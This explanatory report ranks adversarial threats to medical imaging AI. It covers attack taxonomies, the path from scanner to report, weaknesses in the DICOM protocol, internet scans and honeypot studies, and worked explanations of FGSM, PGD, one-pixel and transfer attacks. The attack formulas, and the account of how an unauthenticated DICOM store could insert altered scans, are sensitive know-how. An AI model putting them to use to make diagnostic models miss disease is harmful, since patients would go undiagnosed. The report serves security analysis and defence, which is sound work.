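# Ranking the threats of adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI

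## What is a threat ranking for attacks on medical imaging AI?

A threat ranking for medical imaging AI is an ordered list of the ways someone could deliberately make a diagnostic model fail. Hospitals, manufacturers and regulators can use it to deal with the most pressing attacks first. The list might include an attack in which an intruder on a hospital network intercepts the chest X-ray of a patient with pneumonia on its way to a model that checks for the disease. The intruder changes the brightness of thousands of pixels, each by too little for the eye to notice, and the model reports no pneumonia. A radiologist who opened the altered image would still see the cloudy patch in the lung.

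This attack's rank depends on how the intruder got onto the network, whether the same trick would work on another patient's image, whether anyone has done it outside a laboratory, and who looks at the X-ray after the model does.

### What the models do

*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveys security research on healthcare AI, and its current version covers work up to 2025. It divides diagnostic imaging into classification, detection and segmentation. A classification model puts a whole image into a category, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. A detection model marks where something suspicious appears in the image. A segmentation model labels each pixel to outline a tumour or an organ.

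Commercial products put these abilities to different uses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared a detection product called Chest XRay, which locates suspected abnormalities in the chest, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Other software does triage, which means sorting the radiologist's worklist so that urgent cases come first. Hall (2026), in *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software*, reported on one such program, which flags X-rays that suggest a collapsed lung or air trapped in the middle of the chest. (The designation speeds up the FDA's review; it is not permission to sell.)

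Imaging dominates FDA authorizations of medical AI. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) counted 1,430 AI devices authorized by the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of those authorized from 2023 to 2025. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted more than 1,600 by September 2026. It is much less clear how many of these devices are used daily. When Chang and colleagues surveyed 106 US healthcare workers, 64.2% reported AI in electronic health records and relatively few reported it in imaging. But only about one respondent in eight was a physician, so the survey is weak evidence about AI use in radiology departments.

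A clinician usually looks at the image as well as the model's output, but there are exceptions. In April 2018 the FDA announced its approval of the first vision algorithm that could diagnose without a clinician's input, a test for diabetic eye disease. In 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained European clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Drafting reports falls between full autonomy and giving a second opinion. Aidoc was developing a feature that would write preliminary reports for more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*).

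### Attacks, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial attack is a deliberate act meant to make a machine-learning model give a wrong, harmful or revealing output. A blurred scan can also lead a model to miss pneumonia, but that error is accidental. An attacker may also change tactics once the hospital fixes the problem.

The intruder in the X-ray case uses evasion, which means changing the input to a trained model so that it makes an error. The small, calculated change to the pixel values is called a perturbation. An attacker with access before training ends can instead try poisoning, changing the training data or labels so that the model learns something wrong. Other attackers query the model to find out whose scans it was trained on, or to copy it.

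How much the attacker knows about the model makes a large difference to what is possible. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes three levels in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning:

- In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. That is a lot to assume of an intruder, and researchers study the case mainly to learn how a system holds up against the worst possible opponent.
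- In a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals, though he may be able to submit images and read the answers. NIST considers these attacks the most practical, because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.
- Grey-box attacks cover the range in between. The attacker might know the architecture, for example, but not the numerical parameters that the model learned in training.

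Authors do not apply these labels consistently. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, the paper that brought the subject into medicine, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) called some of their attacks black-box. They developed these attacks on a surrogate model, which they trained themselves as a stand-in for the target, and then used them against the target. But the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, so the attacker knew part of the target's design and the attack was grey-box by NIST's definition. Ranking attacks by the label in the abstract will therefore make some of them look easier than they are.

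### Vulnerability, threat and risk

Security analysts distinguish between these three words, which most people use almost interchangeably. Much of the vocabulary comes from NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which covers all kinds of information systems.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone or something could exploit. The X-ray case has at least two: the model changes its answer after a trivial change to the pixels, and the network delivers an altered image without checking it. A threat is an event or circumstance that could do harm through the system, such as an intruder altering the image. Threats in the NIST guide also include accidents. For example, a server can go offline because of an attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake or a power cut. A ranking of adversarial attacks covers only the deliberate threats.

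Risk combines the likelihood of an attack with the harm it would do, so it can differ between two hospitals with the same vulnerability. Suppose both run the same pneumonia model, and one keeps it on a machine with no outside connection. The model is just as easy to fool there, but an intruder on the internet cannot reach it, so the risk from that kind of attack is lower. A paper that shows a model is fragile establishes a vulnerability, but assessing the risk also requires specifying who would attack, by what route, and with what result for patients.

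Estimating likelihood is the hard part of ranking threats. The guide suggests that organisations estimate it from historical evidence and other data for accidents, while for attacks they typically judge the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. An analyst can rarely observe an unknown attacker's intent, so it makes sense to rely on features of the attack itself.

### The three criteria

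*Required access* is what an attacker must know, reach and be able to change for the attack to work. The intruder in the X-ray case needs access to the hospital network and enough knowledge of the model to calculate the perturbation, whereas a dishonest eye doctor who sticks a printed pattern on his own camera lens does not need to enter any computer system. Even complete knowledge of a model is not enough for an evasion attack, because the attacker must also be able to change the images the model receives.

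Access also depends on who the attacker is. Chang and colleagues asked their 106 respondents how feasible it would be for various people to alter the data that go into a healthcare AI system. The average rating was 2.40 for patients, 4.58 for healthcare practitioners and 5.18 for cybercriminals, where a higher number means more feasible. These ratings are opinions, mostly from people who do not run hospital networks, and nobody tested them against actual break-ins. They still suggest that a ranking should take insiders seriously.

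*Scalability* is the number of images, patients or hospitals that one prepared attack can affect with little further effort. An attack scales badly if the attacker must calculate a new perturbation for each X-ray, whereas the pattern on the lens would affect every photograph the camera took afterwards. Finlayson and colleagues proposed the lens attack as a scenario and tested such patterns only by adding them to digital images.

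That last detail belongs to the third criterion, *prior demonstration*, which is the most realistic setting in which an attack has already worked. An attack on a model that researchers built from public data ranks lower on this criterion than the same attack on a commercial product in a working hospital. A count of publications would be a poor substitute. Of the 109 studies that Chang and colleagues collected on the security and privacy of healthcare AI, about 39% dealt with evasion by altered inputs and only about 7% with attacks that put a model out of service. The difference may reflect what is convenient to study as much as what criminals are likely to do, because researchers can test evasion on a public dataset without a hospital's help.

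An attack can score high on one criterion and low on another. Poisoning a widely used model before its release could reach many hospitals at once, so it scores high on scalability, but it requires access that few people have. Anyone who ranks threats must decide how much weight to give each criterion, whether or not they state the weights.

### Why severity is a separate question

None of the three criteria measures how badly a patient would be harmed. The same altered image, equally easy to make, can cause anything from no harm to a missed disease, depending on how the model is used. If a radiologist reads every X-ray carefully, the model's false "no pneumonia" may do no harm. If the model sorts the worklist, the patient may wait for hours at the bottom of it. If the software signs off normal images on its own, as Vara's does for mammograms, perhaps no one will look at the image until the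 patient comes back sicker.

In the NIST guide, the chance that an event causes harm and the size of that harm are also separate judgements, and an organisation can report several kinds of harm without merging them into one figure. That seems wise for hospitals, because a false bill and a missed cancer do not obviously belong on one scale.

Scalability can overlap with severity. The guide lets organisations consider how many resources an event would affect when they judge its impact, so a ranking could count the number of patients twice, under both scalability and severity. The simplest remedy is to define severity as the harm to one affected patient and count the number of patients only under scalability.

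### Why an order and not only a list

A hospital needs a ranking of threats because its security budget is limited and the defences do not substitute for one another. Suppose it can afford only one of two projects this year. It could have each scanner store a digital fingerprint of every image, so that staff can spot later tampering, or it could pay for an audit of the data on which its suppliers trained their models. The fingerprints would expose the intruder in the X-ray case, but they would not help against poisoned training data or a pattern on the lens, which is already in the picture when the camera takes it. To choose between the projects, the hospital needs to know which attack ranks higher. NIST defines risk assessment as including prioritizing, along with identifying and estimating, and lists the funding of security programmes among the decisions that an assessment can inform.

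A wrong choice can also last a long time, because hospital systems change slowly. Finlayson and colleagues gave the example of the codes that US hospitals use to record diagnoses. In 2013 most hospitals still used an edition from 1978, although its successor had appeared in 1990. Estimates put the cost of switching at up to $20 million for a major health centre.

When a hospital blocks one route of attack, attackers may quickly turn to a weaker target or a different method, which the NIST guide calls threat shifting. A ranking that was right when analysts wrote it can therefore become wrong because the hospital acted on it. The guide warns that any risk assessment is useful only for a limited time.

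### Where the subject came from

Researchers had known for some years that small changes to an image could mislead a vision model. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues added the argument that medicine offers both motive and opportunity for such attacks, and in tests they fooled three medical classifiers they had built themselves.

The likely motive for these attacks is mostly money. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate put the cost of medical fraud at as much as $272 billion in 2011. Some doctors and hospitals already choose billing codes that pay more than the patient's condition warrants. If insurers began to require an algorithm to confirm a diagnosis before they paid, a dishonest doctor would gain by fooling the algorithm. A dermatologist, for example, could perturb photographs of borderline moles so that the model always recommends surgery.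 An insurer might alter mildly positive images to push the model towards a negative result and avoid paying for operations, and a drug company might alter the scans in a clinical trial to favour its product.

They traced the opportunity for attacks to features of medical imaging itself. Specialists often disagree about a diagnosis, so an expert who reviews a borderline case may not notice that anyone has interfered. Scans follow standard positions and exposures, so an attacker doesn't have to handle the changing light and angles that complicate an attack on a self-driving car. Many medical models start from the same few published architectures, so an attack prepared on one may work on another. Sending in a different patient's scan would be a simpler fraud, but X-rays and retinal photographs are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, and a checking program could catch the swap. A perturbed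 image avoids this problem because it still comes from the right patient.

The argument about opportunity is stronger because it rests on observable facts. The argument about motive depended on a forecast that insurers would come to require algorithmic confirmation, which the authors thought close to inevitable, and their fraud scenarios were openly hypothetical. They showed that someone could profit from such an attack under certain payment rules, but not that anyone had tried.

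Two years later, *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) repeated the concern about fraud and added a finding from device security that imaging systems had the most security issues among connected medical devices in use. The two points rarely appear together because the subjects developed as separate literatures. Device security specialists rank weaknesses in scanners, servers and networks, usually without considering how a model behaves, while machine learning specialists study the model and tend to assume the attacker has access. NIST's 2025 taxonomy keeps this separation, leaving attacks on the platforms that host AI to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Chang and colleagues also found that security and biomedical researchers differ in the technologies they study and the attackers they assume.

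Attacking a model with an altered X-ray involves both conventional computer security and machine learning. The intruder must first get access to the image, which depends on passwords, servers and network connections, and then change it in a way that fools the model. An analyst who knows only computer security may rate the attack as routine data tampering, while one who knows only machine learning may not consider how the intruder got in.

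## Where can an attacker interfere between the scanner and the report?

A CT scan passes through at least half a dozen computers before a radiologist signs the report, and an intruder who controls any of them may be able to interfere with the diagnosis. These computers, the connections between them and the systems that train the model make up the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could read, change or block the data or the model.

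### From the scanner to the radiologist's screen

In the scanner, an X-ray tube circles the patient while detectors on the opposite side measure how much radiation gets through. A technologist runs the scan from a control computer, which also holds the patient's name and the scan settings. Reconstruction software turns the measurements into a stack of cross-sections. These then travel over the hospital network to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), where the hospital stores and retrieves its images.

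A program called a gateway picks out the scans that suit a particular AI model and sends copies to that model. The model runs on an inference server, in the hospital or in a supplier's data centre. Its result goes back to the PACS or to the radiologist's worklist, and the radiologist opens the scan and the result together. Hospitals arrange these parts differently, but most have some version of each.

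| Step | What an attacker could read | What an attacker could change | What an attacker could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Raw measurements | Calibration or detector readings | The examination |
| Control computer | Patient's name, scan settings | Identity, settings, radiation dose | Use of the scanner |
| Image reconstruction | Measurements and finished slices | The slices, before any other copy exists | Production of images |
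| Hospital network | Unencrypted images and patient details | Pixels or patient details in transit | Delivery |
| PACS | The whole archive, including old scans | Stored scans, by adding, replacing or deleting | Access for the whole hospital |
| Gateway | Every scan on its way to the model | The model's copy, or the choice of model | Forwarding to the model |
| Inference server | Submitted scans, the model's parameters | The model or its decision threshold | The model's answers |
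| Returned result | The finding | The finding | The finding, or an urgent alert |
| Radiologist's screen | Images and draft report | The displayed image, the worklist, the report | Reading of the scan |

The point of entry determines who sees the altered image. If an intruder replaces a scan in the PACS before the gateway copies it, the radiologist and the model both see the forgery, so it has to fool the radiologist too. If the intruder alters only the gateway's copy, the radiologist still has the true scan and may notice that the model's answer doesn't match it.

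An attacker who can change the returned result doesn't need to fool the model. He can change "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia" in a message without any machine learning. This isn't strictly an adversarial attack, since the model answered correctly. Evasion is useful mainly when the attacker can alter the image but not the result, perhaps because he controls only a computer next to the scanner. A ranking restricted to attacks on the model could leave out an easier attack that does the same harm.

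The computers next to scanners can be old and have known security flaws. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of IDx-DR, a program that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. The researchers found no known flaws in one camera that supplies the photographs, but it came with a Windows 7 computer that did have them. Malware on that computer could alter the photographs before IDx-DR received them. The program's developers had assessed the security of their own software but not of the camera.

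Blocking has the clearest record of real harm. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that ransomware attacks in 2024 on the hospital group Ascension and the payments company Change Healthcare forced hospitals to cancel procedures, divert ambulances and chart by hand. Losing only the AI model is much less serious if a radiologist can do the work without it. *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023), a study by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, considers an imagined radiology practice that uses a model to detect osteoporosis in X-rays. The agency judged that this practice could manage without the model for a few days, but rated the need for accurate and confidential data as critical.

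### The training path

To develop the model in the same scenario, the practice collects X-rays of former patients, along with their age, sex and body mass index, and its radiologists label each image as showing osteoporosis or not. Because the practice has too few images to train a neural network from scratch, its data scientists download one that a large technology company has already trained on public images, and retrain only the last layers. They use rented cloud servers, with 80% of the X-rays for training and the rest for checking and testing.

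This gives outsiders and insiders several ways in:

- During data collection, anyone with access to the database could copy records, swap images or delete them.
- During labelling, a malicious radiologist could mark images wrongly. ENISA suggests three motives: prejudice against a group of patients, fear that AI will take the radiologist's job, or a bribe from a competitor.
- Public datasets are open to everyone, so an attacker can use them to build a surrogate of the hospital's model. Whoever controls the published copy can also change it for later users.
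- Pretrained weights, the numerical parameters of the downloaded network, come from outside the practice. A tampered file could reach everyone who downloads it.
- An attacker could replace an update to the model, or block it and so keep a flawed version in service.

The clinical and training paths also meet, because the practice saves new patients' images and diagnoses and retrains the model on them when its accuracy falls too low. An altered scan can therefore harm the patient first and the model later. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that many patients share the same hospital equipment, so an intruder who controlled it for long enough could alter enough data to poison the next version of the model. This would take far more altered inputs than misleading the model once.

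### Turning the map into a list of threats

Analysts usually redraw such a system as a data-flow diagram with four kinds of element: external entities (the people and outside systems that use the system), processes (running programs), data stores (which hold information), and data flows (which carry information between the others). They then draw trust boundaries between zones under different control, such as the hospital's network and a supplier's cloud. They examine whatever crosses a boundary and may treat what stays inside one as safe, so an analyst who draws a single boundary around the whole hospital network can overlook an intruder already inside it.

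STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, supplies six types of threat to look for at each element. Its name is made up of their initials. All six apply to a process, so the inference server makes a good example:

- *Spoofing:* an intruder's computer poses as the gateway and submits scans of its own.
- *Tampering:* an intruder replaces the model with one that misses tumours.
- *Repudiation:* an employee changes the decision threshold and can deny it later because the server keeps no log.
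- *Information disclosure:* an intruder copies patients' scans or the model's parameters.
- *Denial of service:* a flood of requests keeps genuine scans waiting.
- *Elevation of privilege:* a user with permission only to submit scans gains an administrator's powers.

For a data flow, the method considers only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

*Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) applies STRIDE to a healthcare system that collects blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen readings from patients at home. The system handles no images, but a hospital that develops its own imaging model would have similar stages of training and operation. The paper's diagram of the system has two external entities, ten processes, two data stores, 25 data flows and six trust boundaries.

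One of the flows carries a patient's data to the model. Tampering with that data amounts to evasion. Eavesdropping on the flow would expose private data, and could also give the attacker the queries and answers needed to build a surrogate model and prepare an evasion attack.

Jaal and Bahsi found 18 threats to the machine-learning parts of the system. Ten were conventional, such as stolen data or a flood of requests, and eight were adversarial, such as poisoning and evasion. Four experts agreed that the threats were relevant but named some that deserved more attention, including insiders and backdoors.

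ENISA listed 13 threats for its osteoporosis scenario. Five mainly concern security: a break-in to the diagnostic system, evasion, human error, data disclosure, and poisoning through false labels. The other eight are mostly data protection failures, such as keeping records too long or using them for another purpose, though they also include inaccurate data and an unsuitable or biased model. ENISA considered evasion possible only for an attacker who had already compromised a component, such as the scanner or the X-ray software.

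The totals are not good evidence that one system is in more danger than the other. Jaal and Bahsi left out a full privacy analysis, and any analyst can lengthen a list of threats by dividing the diagram more finely.

Neither list is a ranking. Jaal and Bahsi left prioritization to future work. ENISA graded the severity of seven kinds of impact, but it rated five of them "high" and put physical injury to a patient on the same level as damage to the practice's reputation. A hospital can't use such grades to decide which threat to deal with first.

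Another weakness of STRIDE, according to Elnawawy and colleagues, is that it puts every way of altering the data under "tampering" without distinguishing how the attacker did it. Malware on the camera's computer and interception on the network get the same label, although they require different access. An analyst has to add that information before using the list to rank threats.

### Twenty authorized devices

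Elnawawy and colleagues also tried to find out how many commercial products have a plausible route of attack. They chose 20 of the 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by late 2022, covering 13 of 15 medical specialties. Two of the 20 were radiology devices, although several others also process images.

Elnawawy and colleagues used public documents to assess 20 devices. They identified the machine-learning technique in each device and looked for published attacks on that technique. They then listed the cameras, sensors and connections that work with the device, and searched for known flaws in them that would let someone carry out the attack. In the slides for their conference talk, they reported that 16 of the 20 devices were vulnerable to attack after deployment.

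The 16 is best understood as the number of devices for which the researchers could piece together an attack route from documented weaknesses. They didn't break into the products themselves. For six of the 20 devices they had to guess the type of algorithm, and they state in the paper that a published attack on a technique does not prove that a particular device is vulnerable. The one attack they carried out used a public model for predicting blood glucose as a stand-in for a commercial app.

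The results also go out of date quickly. In 2024, the researchers found no known flaw in the equipment that sends data to ABMD, a radiology product that measures bone density from CT scans. *SAMD*, a follow-up from the same group (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), used an automated tool to search for flaws around five authorized devices. After checking the results by hand, the researchers judged that six flaws could let an attacker feed false data to ABMD. They found 36 such flaws across the five devices, of which 35 had become known in 2025 and 14 still had no patch. The flaws were mostly recent partly because the tool retrieved only the ten latest records for each technology. Even so, a hospital that relied on the 2024 assessment would not have known about them.

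### Why DICOM is weak

Most of the clinical path depends on DICOM, the standard file format and network protocol for medical images, which dates from 1993. A DICOM file combines the pixels with details such as the patient's name, date of birth and examination. To send or request files, a computer first opens a connection called an association, in which it sends its own name (its AE title) and the name of the server it is contacting.

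A server can refuse names it does not recognize, but this is poor protection because the names travel as readable text and any computer can use any name. The protocol also has a field for a password or another proof of identity, but the field is optional and the standard allows servers to ignore it.

Once a server has accepted the association, most products carry out commands without asking for further proof. Yaben and colleagues describe five:

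- C-ECHO tests whether the server responds.
- C-FIND searches its records.
- C-GET retrieves files.
- C-MOVE sends files to another address.
- C-STORE places a file on the server.

C-FIND and C-GET threaten privacy. C-STORE matters most for an attack on a diagnostic model, because an intruder could use it to put an altered scan into an archive from which the gateway copies scans. None of the commands can operate the scanner, because the protocol doesn't support remote control of imaging hardware.

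Encryption is optional too. According to DICOM's website, the standard "merely facilitates the use of encryption but does not mandate it", and the choice belongs to vendors and hospitals. Products that adopt the secure-connection profile in DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) must encrypt their traffic, but a hospital may still configure the server not to check the identity of the computer that connects. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, a report by Huq and Alves from the security company Trend Micro, found encryption on only 0.14% of 3,627 servers exposed to the open internet. It also found that 44% of the servers fell into groups with identical software configurations, so one working exploit might open many of them, which would make the attack more scalable.

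To find the cause, Yaben and colleagues installed six products from five vendors. None required authentication for a DICOM association, and only one checked AE titles by default. The team ran the tests with the Windows firewall off, so the results apply to the products themselves. A hospital with a well-configured firewall would be harder to reach.

### The 2026 internet scan

In January 2026 the same team searched the internet for publicly reachable DICOM services. They scanned the entire IPv4 address range three times, trying five ports that DICOM software commonly uses. When a DICOM service answered, their program requested an association without credentials and then sent a C-ECHO. It stopped there to avoid accessing patient data.

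About 3.1 million addresses responded, and 6,646 of them appeared to run DICOM. Many of these were not real medical systems. Security researchers set up honeypots, decoy servers that record what intruders do, and some networks answer on almost every port to study scanners. The team removed 1,419 addresses that offered DICOM on more than three of the five ports, which real installations rarely do, and another 1,194 that left out identifying details the standard requires. Three smaller filters caught servers that repeated the request back, sent malformed replies or carried the known signature of a decoy. Some addresses failed more than one test, and the filters together removed 2,625, or 39% of the apparent DICOM servers.

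Of the 4,021 that remained, 42 refused the association. The other 3,979 accepted it without credentials and answered the C-ECHO. Based on the version each server reported, the team identified 1,551 services running software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. They did not test the flaws.

The count may be too low because the team scanned from a single location and missed services on unusual ports, so they treat their figures as lower bounds. It could also be too high if some decoys survived the filters. The population of services also changes quickly. About half of those the team reached in January no longer responded in April, probably because many were temporary or had changed address.

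The team could link only five addresses to hospitals and several to clinics, so it is also unclear how many of the services belong to hospitals. One of the five, a European hospital with severely outdated software, was still reachable in May. The rest of the 3,979 may include research and veterinary systems, but probably not only those. An earlier scan by Yazdanmehr, which Yaben and colleagues cite, found 3,806 open servers that exposed more than 16 million personal records.

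**The scan shows that outsiders can connect to thousands of DICOM imaging systems without a password, but not that they can reach or fool a diagnostic model behind one.** It didn't test any models, and many of the systems may have none. To attack a model this way, an intruder would have to place an altered image on the server, the gateway would have to forward it, and the model would have to give the wrong answer. The scan provides evidence only for the first step, and that evidence is indirect, because a server that answers a C-ECHO from a stranger may still reject a C-STORE.

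### What visitors did to the decoys

To see who exploits such openings, the team ran two honeypots for 324 days, from June 2025 to April 2026. One was on their university's network and the other on a cloud server in Frankfurt. Both used Dicompot, a program that imitates a DICOM server, and held records for 50 invented patients. Dicompot recorded 23,405 sessions, but most were ordinary network noise, including traffic from a scanner that belonged to the university. After filtering, 4,998 sessions remained.

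Visitors from 131 addresses sent a C-ECHO, but only three sources went on to search the records, and nobody retrieved an image. The three sources made 15 queries, each of which returned all 50 patients. Twelve of the queries came from an academic institution that says it scans only for harmless purposes. Another source used a commercial image viewer, which suggests that a person was searching manually.

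Yaben and colleagues suspect that the more skilled visitors recognized the servers as decoys and left. This is possible, because Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, had labelled both as honeypots. But many visitors may only have been cataloguing which addresses respond, with no interest in patients.

A more convincing decoy helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Elzer, Mongardini and colleagues (2026), most of them from the same group, built *DICOMHawk*, a honeypot with realistic patient records, real anonymized scans and a PACS login page. Shodan classified it as a medical device. When the researchers ran it alongside Dicompot for 86 days, DICOMHawk received five record searches and Dicompot four. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they don't suggest that Dicompot was deterring many attackers.

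Over 424 days, with a gap in the records in late 2025, DICOMHawk logged 67 attacks that its makers classed as medical, from 15 addresses. These were 26 record searches, one attempt to retrieve a study and 40 login attempts with medical-sounding names or passwords. Fifteen of the searches came from one academic address, probably as part of a long-running research project. Some of the login attempts could have come from hospital staff who typed their details into the wrong page. The login page also received more than 76,000 other attempts, nearly all aimed at unrelated software.

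DICOMHawk could accept uploaded images, but nobody tried to send one. This is weak evidence about targeted attacks, because neither honeypot was on a hospital's own network, where a determined attacker would be more likely to look. It does suggest that people who search the internet for open DICOM servers mostly want to find and read records, and that altering scans is at least much rarer.

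## How can tiny changes to an image mislead a diagnostic model?

An intruder who controls the computer next to a scanner, but not the message that carries the model's answer, has to mislead the model by changing the image's pixels. Changes too small to see can do this because the model's score depends on tens of thousands of pixels. If each pixel's change moves the score in the same direction, the tiny effects add up to a large one.

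### A worked example

The simplest kind of diagnostic model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score, s, for disease. A brighter pixel raises the score if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50%.

Suppose such a model checks X-rays for pneumonia. Each X-ray measures 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, or 50,176 in total. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in 256 shades, so the smallest possible change is 1/255. The model's weights have an average absolute value of 0.01. The model gives one patient's X-ray a score of −1.52, which corresponds to an 18% probability of pneumonia.

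The attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by one shade and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by one shade. Each of these changes raises the score, and together they raise it by

50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.97

The score is now 0.45 and the probability about 61%. If the model reports pneumonia above 50%, its answer has changed from negative to positive, although no pixel changed by more than one shade. The same method can hide a disease. Reversing every change would lower a patient's probability from 61% to 18%.

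Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the score. If the attacker chose at random whether to brighten or darken each pixel, most of the effects would cancel out. With weights of magnitude 0.01, the score would typically move by about 0.009, which is 224 times less than in the targeted attack. A model can therefore handle grainy scans well and still be easy to attack.

### From the gradient to an attack

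In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so no pixel has a fixed weight. But an attacker who has the network can calculate a gradient for any particular image. The gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the model's error would grow if that pixel became slightly brighter. For small changes to that image, the attacker can use these numbers in place of the simple model's weights.

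Developers use gradients in training, when they adjust the network's parameters to reduce its error. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which dates from 2014, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, y the correct diagnosis and θ the network's parameters. L is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, so almost every pixel moves up or down by exactly ε. In the worked example, FGSM with ε = 1/255 would produce the attacker's changes.

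One step is crude, because the gradient changes as the image does. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and the clip function pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. With ε at 0.02, α at 0.01 and 20 steps, a pixel can reach its limit in two steps. The other 18 steps let the attack reverse pixels that it first moved the wrong way. To get a specific wrong diagnosis, the attacker replaces y with that diagnosis and subtracts the step instead of adding it. A third common method, Carlini-Wagner, has no fixed limit and searches for the smallest change that produces an error.

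All these methods need the network's parameters, which makes them white-box attacks. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues tested PGD under that condition on three classifiers, which detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. Each was a ResNet-50, a standard network, first trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs. The classifiers were right on 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6% of unaltered images. After 20 steps of PGD, all three were wrong on every image. Their average confidence in the wrong answers was 100%, so the confidence score would have given a clinician no warning.

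### Attacks without the gradient

An intruder in a hospital network will rarely have the model's parameters, but if he can submit images and read the model's confidence, he can search by trial and error for changes that mislead it. Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, used such a search to find single pixels that change a diagnosis. Trying every colour at every position in a 224 by 224 image would take about 842 billion attempts, so their program starts with 100 random candidates, each a position and a colour. It makes each of 100 new candidates by adding half the difference between two existing ones to a third. It then compares each old candidate with a new one, keeps whichever worsens the model's answer more, and repeats the process up to 100 times.

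Tsai and colleagues report that changing one or a few pixels misled the model on most of the medical images they tried. The attack has two practical drawbacks. It may need around 10,000 nearly identical queries for one scan, which someone could notice. It also limits the number of pixels changed but not how much each one changes, so an altered pixel may be a bright dot on a dark background.

An attacker who can't query the target model can prepare the perturbation on a surrogate model, and it may also work on the target, which is called transfer. When the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, Finlayson and colleagues' transferred PGD attacks cut the target's accuracy to 0.01% on the retinal photographs, 15.1% on the chest X-rays and 37.9% on the skin photographs.

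In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues tested how much the similarity between surrogate and target affects an attack's success. They trained two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. Some networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and others started from random parameters. Some surrogates learned from the same images as the target, and others from different images in the same collection. The attacker could not query the target.

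The table reports AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a model that ranks every diseased image below every healthy one has an AUROC of 0. The values are averages over FGSM and PGD attacks, with ε at 0.02 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, or about two and a half shades out of 256.

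| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Both started from ImageNet* | | | |
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different architecture, same data | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| *Both started from random parameters* | | | |
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
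| Same architecture, different data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architecture, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, different data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

On retinal photographs, attacks damaged the target model's performance, and they made it get everything backwards when both it and the attacker's model had been pretrained on ImageNet. Bortsova and colleagues think that such networks keep some of what they learned from everyday photographs and so make similar mistakes. On lymph node images, where ImageNet pretraining had not improved accuracy, it did not help the attacker.

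Attacks transferred least to models trained from random parameters on a small set of private images. In that case, the attack lowered the retinal model's score only from 0.61 to 0.60, but a model that scores 0.61 is of little use to a hospital. When developers make up for the lack of images by starting from parameters pretrained on ImageNet, the score rises to 0.88, and an attack made with a similar surrogate model cuts it to 0.13.

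To check whether noise alone caused the damage, the team randomly shuffled each perturbation's pixels and repeated the test. At the same strength, the shuffled versions left the X-ray and lymph node results unchanged and lowered the retinal result by 0.01. This matches the coin-toss calculation.

More recent work has tried transfer attacks on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six of these models with 1,000 medical images. Their surrogates were four versions of CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with descriptions. The attack changed pixels by up to 16 shades, but only in background areas, away from the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis. It also drew the surrogates' attention towards those areas.

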